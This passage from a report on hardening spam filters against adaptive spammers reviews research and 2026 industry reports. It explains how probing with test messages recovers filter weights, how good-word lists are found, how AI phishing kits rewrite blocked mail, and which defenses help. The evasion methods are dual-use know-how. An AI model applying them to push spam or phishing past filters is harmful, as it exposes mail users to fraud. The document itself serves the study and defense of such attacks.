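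Algorithm PD is also limited against new tricks because Colbaugh and colleagues derived its 20 combined features from the 2,000 training emails alone. A word that appears in none of those emails has no effect on the features. If a spammer replaces "pills" with a spelling that first appeared two years later, the filter treats the word as missing, just as a bag-of-words filter would. A message containing only a picture gives the filter almost nothing to score. The spammer's shift a can only change the balance of existing features, so the game cannot prepare the filter for kinds of evidence that those features do not record.

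Studying individual tricks may therefore be more useful to a filter's owner than studying averages. Bhuthegowda describes how Guerra and colleagues (2010) examined changes in SpamAssassin's rules between releases and tested different releases on collections of spam. SpamAssassin's rules suit this purpose because many of them look for one specific trick. If an old rule still matches new spam, spammers are still using that trick. If it no longer matches anything, they may have dropped the trick, possibly because the rule worked, and might use it again if the developers removed the rule.

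## What happens when the spammer probes the hardened filter?

Colbaugh and colleagues tested Algorithm PD on spam from people who had never faced it. But a spammer can open an account with an email provider, send test messages to that account and see which ones the filter delivers. In two 2005 papers, Lowd and Meek studied how much a spammer can learn this way. Their results suggest that if a linear filter is hardened, a spammer will take longer to find a message that gets through but can still find one.

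### What verdicts reveal

In Lowd and Meek's model, the spammer sees only verdicts, not weights, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. The spammer also has an ideal sales message xᵃ and wants to

minimize Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ| over all messages x that the filter delivers

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The spammer does not need to reconstruct the whole filter. It is enough to find one message that gets through at close to the minimum cost, using a number of test messages that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

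If features can take any value, as word frequencies roughly can, the spammer can bring a message right up to the threshold. The spammer can then work out another feature's weight relative to the rest from how much that feature must change to reverse the verdict. The spammer can find this amount precisely with few test messages per feature by repeatedly halving a range, since ten halvings narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

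Once the weights are known approximately, only one feature matters, the one with the most weight per unit of cost. If this is feature f, the minimum cost of closing the gap between the score and the threshold is

gap × a_f / |w_f|

In the toy filter, suppose that disguising words takes 3 units of effort per unit of change and adding them takes 1. Changing "meeting" then shifts the score most per unit of effort, by 1.5, compared with 1.2 for "attached" and 1 for "pills". Closing the gap of 2.5 with "meeting" alone takes 2.5 / 1.5, or about 1.7, units of effort. Lowd and Meek prove that a spammer can get as close to the minimum effort as they like. An owner who spreads the weight more evenly can raise this minimum, but the spammer can still find it.

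Filters that record only whether a word is present are harder to study, because the spammer can't adjust a message by small amounts. A word with a tiny weight affects the verdict only if some combination of other words puts the score almost exactly at the threshold. Finding such a combination is like choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total, which is closely related to the knapsack problem. Lowd and Meek use this to prove that even deciding whether a word can ever affect a verdict is NP-hard.

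Hardening does not protect the filter from probing, because the spammer can ignore words that hardly matter. If every change counts equally, a spammer can always find a disguise with no more than twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts from a message that the filter delivers and treats it as a heavily altered version of the spam. It then drops unneeded changes and replaces pairs of changes with single ones, as long as the filter still delivers the result.

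Suppose the search on the toy filter has reached the message with "meeting" and "attached" added. It can replace both additions with a single change, disguising "pills", which is the minimum. The factor of two comes from these two-for-one replacements. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would lower the score more than the two weakest changes in the spammer's version combined. The search would then have replaced those two changes with that one and continued.

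The proof does not cover yes-or-no features with unequal costs. This gives a filter's owner little reassurance, because the search may still be easy in that case.

### How many test messages it takes

Lowd and Meek tried an optimized version of this search on their Hotmail filters. The simulated spammer could use only English words from a list, and each word added or disguised counted as one change. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list. The table gives medians.

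| Words on the list | Filter | Changes to the message | Above the minimum | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | naive Bayes | 23 | 13.6% | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | logistic regression | 10 | 16.7% | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common in the mail | naive Bayes | 34 | 10.5% | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common in the mail | logistic regression | 12 | 10.8% | 10,000 |
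| 1,000 chosen at random | naive Bayes | 31 | 12.0% | 23,000 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | logistic regression | 12 | 15.8% | 9,000 |

No disguise exceeded the minimum by more than 50%, although the theory allows up to 100%. Even a random list of 1,000 words was enough for the spammer, so keeping the vocabulary secret would have given these filters little protection.

The medians exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of logistic regression runs in which the search never started. In those runs, swapping words in the body of the messages never changed the verdict in a way the search could use. Lowd and Meek expect that a spammer could usually get around this by starting with different messages. The number of test messages varied a lot, and one search against naive Bayes took almost 6.5 million.

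These searches disguise a single message, but in their other paper, Lowd and Meek had the spammer look for a list of good words to add to any spam. The table shows how many of these words it takes to get half the blocked spam through, and how many test messages it takes on average to find them.

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| from public word counts, with no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
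| the first good words found by probing | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| the best good words found by probing | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

Logistic regression looks like the safer filter when the spammer sends no test messages, but it is much easier to evade once he does, because probing uncovers its few words with extreme weights. An experiment without probing can therefore rank two filters in the wrong order.

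Probing is more worthwhile to a spammer when the filter protects more mailboxes. Lowd and Meek think it is reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A personal filter of the kind Graham recommended is safer still, because the spammer normally has no account behind it to test messages on.

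Probing can also work against nonlinear filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a 2020 survey, describes a probing attack by Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) that needed few queries. The survey reports that the attack worked against all five types of classifier they trained, including decision trees and random forests. Their datasets included Spambase.

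### A filter with flatter weights

Lowd and Meek also probed a hardened filter. They retrained logistic regression with ten times the penalty on large weights, which made the weights less extreme, then reran the word searches from the beginning.

Each attack now took 60% to 100% more words. At that rate, the best list for getting half of the blocked spam through would grow from 9 words to between 14 and 18. The searches also took more test messages, but never more than three times as many. Naive Bayes remained harder to evade than the hardened filter. Lowd and Meek expected that an even stronger penalty would make evasion harder but reduce accuracy on unaltered mail.

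This is a modest gain from a very simple defense. The test is unusually informative because the spammer studied the hardened filter itself, and the filter's advantage then shrank to making the spammer use a somewhat longer list of words. Three times as many tests and a few more words at the bottom of an email are unlikely to matter to a spammer sending millions of messages, but they might matter to someone attacking a small organization's filter.

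### Retraining on good-word attacks

Lowd and Meek also tested whether retraining could undo the damage. They used the word lists from the probing attacks to pad spam in one set of 5,000 messages. The simulated spammer added random words from a list of 1,000, one at a time, until the message got through. If 100 words weren't enough, the spammer sent the original message. Lowd and Meek added these messages to the training mail, duplicated them to give them more influence, and tested the retrained filters on another 5,000 messages.

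| Filter | Word list | Loss of blocked spam before retraining | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes | first good words found | 62.5% | none |
| naive Bayes | best good words | 87.2% | none |
| logistic regression | first good words found | 99.8% | none |
| logistic regression | best good words | 99.9% | 0.15% |

The losses are relative to the spam that each filter blocked before the attack. Retraining almost completely reversed them, and the retrained filters blocked slightly more unaltered spam than the originals.

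The recovery is less impressive than it looks because the spam in the final test used words from the same lists as the retraining mail. Lowd and Meek searched for new good words against the filter with flatter weights, but not against the retrained filters. They also used the test mail to choose the number of extra copies, which probably made the results a little too favorable. They "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

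### Can a filter give unreliable answers on purpose?

To hide the weights, the filter's owner might reverse some verdicts at random. Lowd and Meek considered this defense, which would defeat their own search methods, but a spammer could get around it by repeating each test and going by the majority. If the filter independently reversed a tenth of its verdicts, the majority of five tests would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The filter would also block a tenth of the legitimate mail it would otherwise deliver.

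The owner could limit the errors to messages close to the threshold. Inconsistent verdicts would then show the spammer which messages are close, which would help the spammer cross the threshold.

In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove more generally that if a filter's owner can efficiently train a type of filter, a spammer can efficiently copy the trained filter. The spammer labels a collection of messages with the filter's verdicts and trains a filter of the same type on them. This is easier than the owner's task because at least one filter of that type, the one being copied, matches all the verdicts, while there may be none that classifies all real mail correctly.

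The result covers far more than linear filters, but the copy only has to match the original on ordinary messages and may still differ from it on heavily disguised spam. Lowd and Meek's guarantee is narrower but more useful to a spammer, because it covers the disguised message itself.

Vorobeychik and Li checked their result on Enron email and found that a support vector machine was easier to copy accurately than naive Bayes, largely because it learns more effectively from the same number of examples. They therefore see a good learning method as both an advantage and a risk.

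### Switching between filters

An owner can also train several filters and choose one at random for each message. Colbaugh and colleagues divide the features into random groups and train one filter on each group. They call this a moving-target defense.

Suppose we replace the toy filter with two filters, each handling a random half of the mail. Filter A uses "pills" and "attached", filter B uses "free" and "meeting", and both have a threshold of 1.5. The table compares them with the original filter on a message containing "pills" and "free", using the earlier costs of 3 for disguising a word and 1 for inserting one.

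| Change to the message | Cost | Original filter | Random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | blocks all copies | blocks all copies |
| add "meeting" | 1 | blocks all copies | delivers half |
| add "meeting" and "attached" | 2 | delivers all copies | delivers half |
| disguise "pills" | 3 | delivers all copies | delivers half |
| disguise "pills" and add "meeting" | 4 | delivers all copies | delivers all copies |

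Reliable delivery now takes twice as many added words. But a spammer who adds a single word gets half the copies through, whereas the original filter would have blocked them all. Since sending is almost free, half may be good enough. Switching also blocks some legitimate mail. A message that contains "free" and none of the other words scores 2, so filter B blocks it, although the original filter would have delivered it.

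Colbaugh and colleagues model the spammer's messages as changing continuously while the filter in use jumps between a few options that the spammer can't observe. Under their theorem, switching between the filters with equal probabilities is the best schedule if spammers adapt well or if all the filters are equally good. It is still close to the best if these conditions hold only roughly.

Colbaugh and Glass report in *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries* (2013) that the method outperformed standard fixed filters against adaptive attackers. The attack in their earlier spam experiment was more like the one in Algorithm PD than like that of a spammer who sends test messages until one works.

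*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) points out that the experiments on switching used only two filters, with no explanation of how to obtain more with high accuracy. Dividing the vocabulary into ten groups would give an attacker more filters to deal with, but each filter would have only a tenth of the evidence.

The same paper objects that randomization relies on obscurity, contrary to Kerckhoffs' principle. This is only partly fair, because the design doesn't have to be secret. A spammer may know every filter and how often the owner uses each one, yet still be unable to predict which will handle the next message. A more serious problem is that a spammer who knows all the filters can look for a message that passes them all, like the last message in the table.

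### When switching is worth it

Vorobeychik and Li calculated how much switching can confuse a spammer who tries to copy the filter. If the owner uses one filter with probability p and another the rest of the time, and the two disagree on a share Δ of ordinary mail, the best single copy is wrong on a share

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

of the verdicts. Equal probabilities make this as large as possible. But if each filter makes mistakes on 2% of mail, they can disagree on at most 4%, so the best copy is wrong no more than 2% of the time. Accurate filters can't differ much on ordinary mail. In the Enron experiments, switching made copying considerably less accurate when the owner had little training mail, but the advantage faded as the training mail increased and the two filters became more alike.

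An owner who cares about both accuracy and secrecy might expect to use the better filter somewhat more often. Vorobeychik and Li find that the best choice is usually all or nothing. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the error rates of the worse and better filter, and let β, between 0 and 1, be the importance of making the filter hard to copy. The owner should switch evenly if

β Δ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂)

and otherwise always use the better filter. With error rates of 5% and 2% and disagreement on 6% of mail, even switching is best if β is more than one third.

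Vorobeychik and Li then added attacks to the model. If the spammer tailors a message to one of the two filters, choosing between them at random with equal probability is always the best defense. The attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the share of mail on which the filters disagree. If they disagree on 4% of mail, the attack succeeds 98% of the time. The better the filters are, the more alike they must be, and the less switching helps. Vorobeychik and Li say this is not a reason to use bad filters.

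The 98% may be too pessimistic for filters with separate vocabularies, because the calculation assumes that the two filters disagree about an attack no more often than about ordinary mail. In the toy example, hiding "pills" doesn't affect filter B, so the filters now disagree about a message they had agreed on.

For indiscriminate attacks, which aren't tailored to a particular filter, Vorobeychik and Li find that the owner should usually use only the better filter. They think spam tends to be indiscriminate, while phishing emails written for particular victims are more targeted. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach* credits them with proving that equal probabilities are optimal, but leaves out the exception for indiscriminate attacks. A spammer who tunes a bulk message on a test account before sending it, however, fits the targeted model better.

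### Randomness on both sides

In the toy game, the owner chooses between an ordinary filter and one hardened against padding, and the spammer chooses whether to pad. The game has an equilibrium only if both choose at random. At equilibrium, the owner uses the hardened filter 90% of the time, so the spammer gains nothing on average by padding. The spammer pads on 10% of days, so the owner's average loss is the same with either filter.

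If the owner announces that the hardened filter will be used with a probability just above 90%, a rational spammer stops padding. The owner then loses only when the hardened filter is used and blocks the pharmacist's note. The average loss is just over 9, compared with 10 for using the hardened filter all the time. Probing doesn't reduce this advantage, because the owner doesn't need to keep the probability secret. But the game doesn't include the option of disguising "pills", which gets spam past both filters every time.

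*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) extends the prediction games of Brückner and colleagues by giving each side a probability distribution over its possible strategies. In tests on spam, malware and handwritten digits, the resulting classifiers had a better balance between detected attacks and false alarms than earlier hardened ones, even when the attacks differed from those assumed in the design. This result is more convincing than a test on the assumed attack alone, but an attack can differ from the assumed one without being designed to defeat the classifier.

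### What counts as an adaptive test

A test is easy to pass, and tells us little about a hardened filter, if the attacker can't adapt to the filter. In *Evasion Attacks*, for example, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tested a DistilBERT spam filter for text messages that was 98.75% accurate on 558 unaltered messages. They then applied a fixed sequence of mild changes to a few spam messages: character substitutions, extra spaces and a short friendly phrase at the end. The filter still caught every message it had caught before the changes.

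The changes did not depend on how the filter responded, and the paper does not claim that the filter is robust in general. In Salman and colleagues' tests, look-alike letters alone got most spam past another DistilBERT filter.

Cleaning also had a drawback for one of the messages. The filter missed the original but caught the version with character substitutions. When Hummel and colleagues cleaned the text first, the filter missed it again.

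An experiment on handwritten digits in the same paper shows how much the strength of an attack matters. Both attacks in the table used full knowledge of the classifier and could change each pixel by the same amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. One changed the image once, and the other improved its change over 20 steps.

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, 20-step attack |
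|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% |

A researcher who tried only the one-step attack would have greatly overestimated the classifier's resistance. Hummel and colleagues also tried a simple defense, rounding each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels. Under the 20-step attack with a limit of 0.15, the rounding raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.6%. But they computed the altered images for the classifier without rounding. An attacker who knew about the rounding could have allowed for it, so 46.6% may be too high. The spelling-repair experiments on phishing emails had the same weakness.

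Hummel and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner (2017) showing that many apparent defenses for image classifiers fail against stronger or better-tuned attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defenses, even though the developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attackers.

A sound test of a spam filter would give the attacker the complete defense, including any cleaning program, the training method and the probabilities of any random choices. The attacker would search for disguises that get past the whole system, and search again each time the owner retrained the filter. The tester would also run unaltered spam and legitimate mail through the same version of the filter at a fixed false positive rate. Otherwise the tester would miss failures like that of Dalvi and colleagues' filter,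 which can deliver unaltered spam.

The tester also needs to check that the attack is any good. One way is to raise the budget until the filter fails. A spammer with no limit could turn the spam into an ordinary legitimate message, so if the attack still fails, the search is probably at fault. Lowd and Meek had a better check, because they could calculate the minimum number of changes needed to get past the filter and compare their search's result with it. That calculation is practical for linear filters but not for transformers.

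A spammer with complete knowledge of the filter is a worst case, and few real spammers have that knowledge. The test is therefore worth repeating with an attacker who sees only the filter's verdicts and can send a limited number of messages. If the filter withstands only the second attacker, its protection depends on limiting spammers' access to it.

Language models make weak tests even less informative. In 2005, Lowd and Meek expected that spammers could use a language model to turn a list of good words into plausible sentences, and that a filter looking for lists of unrelated words would then miss the attack. Current models can reword an entire message and try again when a filter blocks it. A test on a fixed collection of ChatGPT emails leaves out these retries. Liu and colleagues' adaptive attacks on a prompt-injection detector came closer to a realistic test, but they don't show how well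 a spam filter would perform against a model that revises its messages after each verdict.

### Which spam defenses have faced an informed attacker?

Several of the defenses for email have faced a simulated attacker with some knowledge of the hardened filter.

| Defense | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| flatter weights, Lowd and Meek | verdicts on test messages | 60% to 100% more words needed |
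| adversary-aware naive Bayes, Dalvi and colleagues | verdicts, used to train an ordinary naive Bayes copy | did better than plain naive Bayes in every round |
| averaged filters, Biggio and colleagues | all the weights | changing fewer than 20 words reduced average detection to 80% |
| harder-to-evade vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues | all the weights, or estimates of them | caught more spam, but 20 changes got nearly everything through |
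| scoring parts separately, Jorgensen and colleagues | the training mail and vocabulary | caught 74.3%, but over a fifth of what it blocked was legitimate |
| repeated retraining, Bhuthegowda | all the weights | helped when the attack removed words, but less as the budget grew |

Across the experiments, hardening usually forced the attacker to make more changes, but an attacker willing to make them still got a lot of spam through. Bhuthegowda's experiment comes closest to continued competition between spammer and filter.

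The evidence is weaker for many of the other defenses. No attacker had studied the hardened filter in Globerson and Roweis's tests, the tests of Algorithm PD, or the tests of the Nash and Stackelberg filters on later mail. The RETVec tests did use attacks designed for the version under test, but on news articles instead of email.

Even the better-informed attackers in the table could only add, remove or disguise words. None could move the sales pitch into a picture or exploit a fault in the program that splits messages into tokens, as real spammers did. A test that let people try any trick against a hardened filter would be more expensive, but it would cover attacks that the designer left out of the model.

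## Is hardening in advance better than retraining quickly?

Several of the tests described so far compared a hardened filter with one trained once and never updated. Few mail providers work that way, so hardening is worth its drawbacks only if it improves on a filter that is updated promptly.

### A defender who learns from each attack

Security specialists have often treated reacting to attacks as the inferior approach. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) challenged this view with a general model meant for company security chiefs. The model represents a system as a network in which each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each link is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path through the network that earns the attacker a reward at each point. The defender divides a budget B among the links.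 If a link receives an amount d, using it costs the attacker d / w, where w is larger for links that are harder to defend.

A network for spam could be very simple, with one link from "written" to "delivered" for each trick. The defender's budget might be the working time of the filter's engineers.

In each round, the defender divides the budget, and the attacker sees the division and chooses a path. The defender then finds out which links the attacker used and how hard they are to defend, but doesn't need to know what the attacker gained or which other links exist. In the next round, each link that has featured in an attack gets a share of the budget proportional to

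(1/β)^(k/w)

where k is the number of past attacks that used the link, and β is between 0 and 1. A low β means a strong reaction to recent attacks.

Suppose w is 1 for every trick, β is 0.5, and spammers have used padding three times and misspellings once. The two tricks have values of 8 and 2, so the engineers spend 80% of their time on padding and 20% on misspellings. They spend none on picture-only messages, which they have not yet seen. After the first picture-only message arrives, they spend 67% of their time on padding and 17% on each of the other two tricks.

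### How good the guarantee is

Barth and colleagues compare this defender with one who knows the whole system from the start but has to choose a single division of the budget and keep it. They prove that, over T rounds with n links,

average attacker profit against the learner − average attacker profit against the best fixed defense ≤ B√(log n / 2T) + B(log n + m)/T

where m is the average of 1/w. The right-hand side shrinks toward zero as T grows, so in the long run the learner does almost as well as the best fixed defense. A similar result holds for the attacker's return, which is total reward divided by total cost. The attacker may know the current defense completely and does not have to behave rationally, whereas Dalvi and colleagues' filter relied on a spammer who always finds the optimal disguise. The proof also extends to several attackers at once.

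The benchmark is demanding, since no real owner of a hardened filter knows every trick in advance. But the guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With eight equally difficult tricks, a fixed defense that splits the budget evenly makes every attack cost 12.5% of B. After 100 rounds, the bound on the learner's disadvantage is 13.3% of B, so it guarantees nothing against a spammer who rotates through all eight. The bound falls to a tenth of the fixed defense's 12.5% only after about 7,150 rounds. If a round is the time between two retrainings, that takes almost 20 years with daily retraining and about ten months with hourly retraining. These are worst cases, and a learner facing ordinary spammers would probably do much better, but the argument for reacting still depends heavily on how quickly the provider can retrain.

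A spammer who used a new trick in every round would never pay anything, because the learner leaves unseen links undefended. This is consistent with the theorem because a fixed defense budget spread over that many tricks would barely raise the cost of each one.

The model also differs from spam filtering in two ways. In the model, spending more on a link never blocks legitimate mail, and it raises the attacker's cost gradually without ever closing the link. Barth and colleagues chose the gradual effect because they were modeling a company's overall spending, not individual repairs. The theorem therefore supports deciding where to put effort by reacting to attacks, but it does not prove that retraining a particular filter will work.

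### When the defender guesses wrong

A fixed defense can be far from the best one if the defender misjudges the attacker. Barth and colleagues give the example of several targets that look alike, only one of which is worth anything to the attacker. A defender who doesn't know which one it is can only split the budget evenly. With eight targets, attacking the valuable one then takes an eighth of the effort it would take if the defender knew which one to protect. A defender who learns from attacks finds the valuable target by seeing where they go.

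In another example, the defender has a budget of 9 and thinks the attacker wants the largest profit. The defender's best plan is to spend everything on one link and leave the other undefended. But if the attacker cares about return on money spent, the undefended link offers an infinite return. The learning defender can use the same procedure for either goal. Brückner and colleagues had a related problem with their Nash filters, because they could not reliably estimate the spammer's penalty for altering a message.

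Barth and colleagues advise defenders who react to attacks to consider all past attacks but give older ones less weight. Bhuthegowda found that filters trained only on the latest attacked batch generally did worse than those trained on all the batches so far, which is consistent with the first part of this advice.

### Bulk spam and targeted phishing

The model applies only if the defender can see the attacks, move the budget without penalty, and survive long enough to learn. Bulk spam meets these conditions fairly well. A large provider receives many copies of the same campaign, some users report it, and an advertisement that gets through does little harm. Retraining a filter requires no new equipment, although labels and engineering time cost money.

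Retraining quickly works less well against targeted phishing, because the provider may receive only one copy of a message and a recipient who falls for it won't report it. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that the security company Cofense classed 18% of the malicious emails it identified in 2025 as conversational. These messages ask for a reply or a routine business action and contain little that a filter could recognize as malicious.

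A single successful attack can also be very damaging. The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026) describes phishing that led to compromised cloud accounts and stolen data. Barth and colleagues say that reacting after the fact is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks because the defender has no next round in which to use what it learned.

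That is true for the victim but not always for the provider, which can use an attack on one customer to protect the others. The same Hacker News article mentions a campaign of a million emails that impersonated chief executives. Each message could cause a serious loss, but a provider that receives a campaign of that size has many chances to learn from it.

### What hardening can save

The strongest reason to harden a filter in advance is the damage that spammers can do before the first retraining. For example, the 2026 campaign with invisible tag characters grew sharply overnight. A text filter vulnerable to those characters and retrained weekly might have let through millions of messages before its first update.

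Hardening can also require fewer new labels than retraining. A simulated attack starts from a message the owner already knows is spam, so the altered version needs no new label. Retraining requires someone to find and label examples of the new trick. Users do much of this work for free, but they make mistakes.

Finally, a hardened filter can make evasion less profitable by forcing the attacker to make more changes. Whether this deters attackers depends on the cost of producing another version of the message, which is falling. Varonis' *AI-Powered Phishing Is Outpacing Traditional Defenses* quotes an estimate by the research firm Gartner that language models cut attack costs by over 95%. If the cost of evasion fell as much, a defense that doubled it would still leave the attacker paying at most a tenth of the original amount. But the estimate covers attacks in general, and Varonis uses it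 to promote its own email protection.

### What hardening costs

Hardening can make a filter less accurate on ordinary mail, even when there is no attack. Brückner and colleagues' Nash filters did worse than unhardened filters on a provider's unaltered mail. Wrongly blocked messages are harder to measure than spam in the inbox because users may never notice them.

Retraining can cause false positives too, because a filter that learns from padded spam may start to treat ordinary words as suspicious.

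Computing time matters more when the owner also retrains often. Nash filters take a long time to train, and adversarial training takes repeated rounds. An owner can tolerate this once a year but much less easily every hour. Hardening can therefore slow the updates that the owner relies on to handle tricks the simulation left out.

Hardening a filter in advance may also waste effort on attacks that never come, which Barth and colleagues consider one of the main disadvantages of proactive security.

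### A calculation with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. A provider handles a million legitimate messages a day. Every 60 days, spammers adopt a new trick and use it in 20,000 messages a day. Until the provider retrains them, the ordinary filter misses 90% of these messages and the hardened filter misses 40%. After retraining, both handle the trick equally well. The hardened filter wrongly blocks 100 more legitimate messages every day than the ordinary one, or 0.01% of the legitimate mail, and the provider considers each of these as bad as 10 missed spam messages.

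Without hardening, the provider misses 20,000 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 10,000 more spam messages for each day of delay. The extra false positives from hardening over 60 days are as bad as 100 × 60 × 10 = 60,000 missed spam messages.

| Retraining delay | Extra spam missed without hardening | Cost of false positives with hardening | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 60,000 | retraining alone |
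| 6 days | 60,000 | 60,000 | no difference |
| 14 days | 140,000 | 60,000 | hardening |

In general, hardening is worthwhile if

(extra spam missed per day) × (days of delay) > (extra false positives per day) × (cost of each) × (days between tricks)

If hardening works against only half of the new tricks, the break-even delay doubles to 12 days. If a blocked legitimate message is as bad as 100 missed spam messages, the break-even delay is 60 days, so hardening is never worthwhile.

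The result changes for a more harmful attack. Suppose the new trick appears in 500 phishing messages a day instead, the filters miss the same shares as before, and each missed message does as much harm as 1,000 pieces of ordinary spam. Each day of delay does as much harm as 500 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 250,000 pieces of ordinary spam, and hardening is the better choice if retraining takes longer than about six hours. This assumes that hardening works as well against phishing as against bulk spam, which is doubtful for a short, politely worded request.

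The provider could also train the hardened filter in advance and switch it on only when a new trick appears. If the provider detects the trick after one day and finishes retraining after six, the hardened filter runs for five days. In that time it stops 50,000 spam messages that the ordinary filter would have missed, and its false positives do as much harm as 5,000 missed spam messages. The provider would have to notice the trick, perhaps from a sudden rise in unusual characters, before it has enough labels to retrain.

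### What mail providers do

Large providers rarely publish how often they retrain their filters, so outsiders can't use real delays in this calculation. In public statements, providers put more emphasis on who sends a message and how that sender behaves.

In *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios*, Ramírez (2026) interviewed Laurie Richardson, Google's head of trust and safety. According to the article, Gmail blocks more than 100 million phishing attempts a day. Richardson's department tries to recognize patterns of behavior and the people behind them, and it looks for signals that Google can share between products. For example, an account that sends phishing emails might also place fraudulent advertisements. Google also classifies text, using tools such as the RETVec vectorizer, but rewriting a message does not change these other signals.

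Providers also check whether a message comes from the domain it names. DKIM attaches a cryptographic signature to the message, and DMARC lets a domain's owner publish instructions for handling mail that fails such checks. *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*, from the trade site that published Alaa, also reports that Outlook.com bounces mail from domains without DMARC, whatever the message contains.

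Some measures work outside the mailbox. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes what happened after the company's Digital Crimes Unit led an operation in March against a service that supplied phishing tools to other criminals. Phishing linked to the service fell by 92% from its earlier average, and no single replacement reached a comparable scale in the following quarter. Microsoft also found attackers diversifying the channels they used, so the operation's overall benefit may have been smaller than the 92% drop. Even so, a test of Microsoft's text classifier could not have predicted that drop.

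### Why a text experiment can't predict the inbox

Almost all the experiments on hardening give a filter the text of a message and record whether it marks the message as spam. In practice, the benefit of a better text filter depends on what the other checks miss. In another invented example, spammers send 10,000 padded messages, and hardening cuts the share that the text filter misses from 60% to 30%.

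| How the spammer sends the mail | Delivered before hardening | Delivered after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| new domain, sender checks stop 95% | 300 | 150 |
| stolen account, sender checks stop none | 6,000 | 3,000 |

The same improvement in the text filter prevents 20 times as many deliveries when the spammer uses a stolen account. The figures in the first row also depend on the two kinds of check failing independently. If the messages that get past the sender checks are also the best written, hardening the text filter might prevent far fewer deliveries.

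An experiment that uses only message text can also overstate how many legitimate emails hardening would block. The toy filter classifies the pharmacist's note about a meeting and free pills as spam, but a provider might deliver it because the two colleagues have written to each other for years. None of the email experiments measured how many false positives such information would prevent.

Inbox delivery can change substantially within months. According to Alaa, the email company Validity found that the share of mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57% in the third. Some of the missing mail may have been unwanted, so this isn't a false positive rate. But the drop is larger than many of the differences between filters in the experiments, and no fixed collection of old emails would have revealed it.

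### How fast attackers adapt now

Two security companies published reports in 2026 that bear on whether retraining can keep up with attackers. Both sell email protection, so they benefit if customers believe older filters no longer work.

The first report, by Varonis, concerns a commercial phishing kit that costs up to $6,000. According to *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026), the kit tests messages against spam filters and automatically rewrites any that they block. Varonis had launched its own AI-based email security product the previous year (Varonis, 2025).

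Varonis' *SpamGPT* describes an earlier kit that already checked whether messages landed in the inbox or the spam folder. The newer kit also automates the next step, so an attacker can try many versions before a provider retrains once. In Barth and colleagues' model, by contrast, the defender can respond after every attack. Hardening may help by making an attacker try more versions, but each extra version now takes little human effort. The kit's existence doesn't show how often it succeeds or whether providers notice its test messages.

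The second report, Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), describes more than a million phishing emails since April that promised shopping rewards and contained harmless text hidden from the reader. This is a form of good-word insertion, and Graham-Cumming's 2003 list already included invisible text. Attackers can now use language models to write different filler for every message. The attackers sent these emails from compromised websites or lookalike domains with valid DKIM signatures, so checking the signature would not have stopped them.

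The million emails are ones that Barracuda detected, so the figure doesn't show how many reached inboxes or how many others it missed. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* supports the general point that hidden content is far more common in spam than in legitimate mail, though Cisco, like Barracuda, sells security products.

Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых*, explains why such an old trick might work again. Conventional mail gateways have long been able to expose hidden text, but AI-based tools treat all the text in a message alike unless their developers train them otherwise. A company that replaces an old filter with a language model can therefore lose a protection it already had. Testing each new filter on old tricks before deployment would reveal this loss. This form of hardening doesn't require predicting new attacks, and removing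 text that the reader can't see doesn't by itself block legitimate mail.

Reacting to attacks can still work well when it relies on something other than wording. Cofense found that 76% of the initial links in malicious emails appeared only once among its customers, but 94% of those links used infrastructure it had seen before. Infosecurity Magazine's *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures* reports that the security company Abnormal AI traced about 89,700 messages to a phishing service over six months because their links followed the same pattern. Exact wording was less useful for connecting these attacks because the service's customers could request AI-written messages for different audiences.
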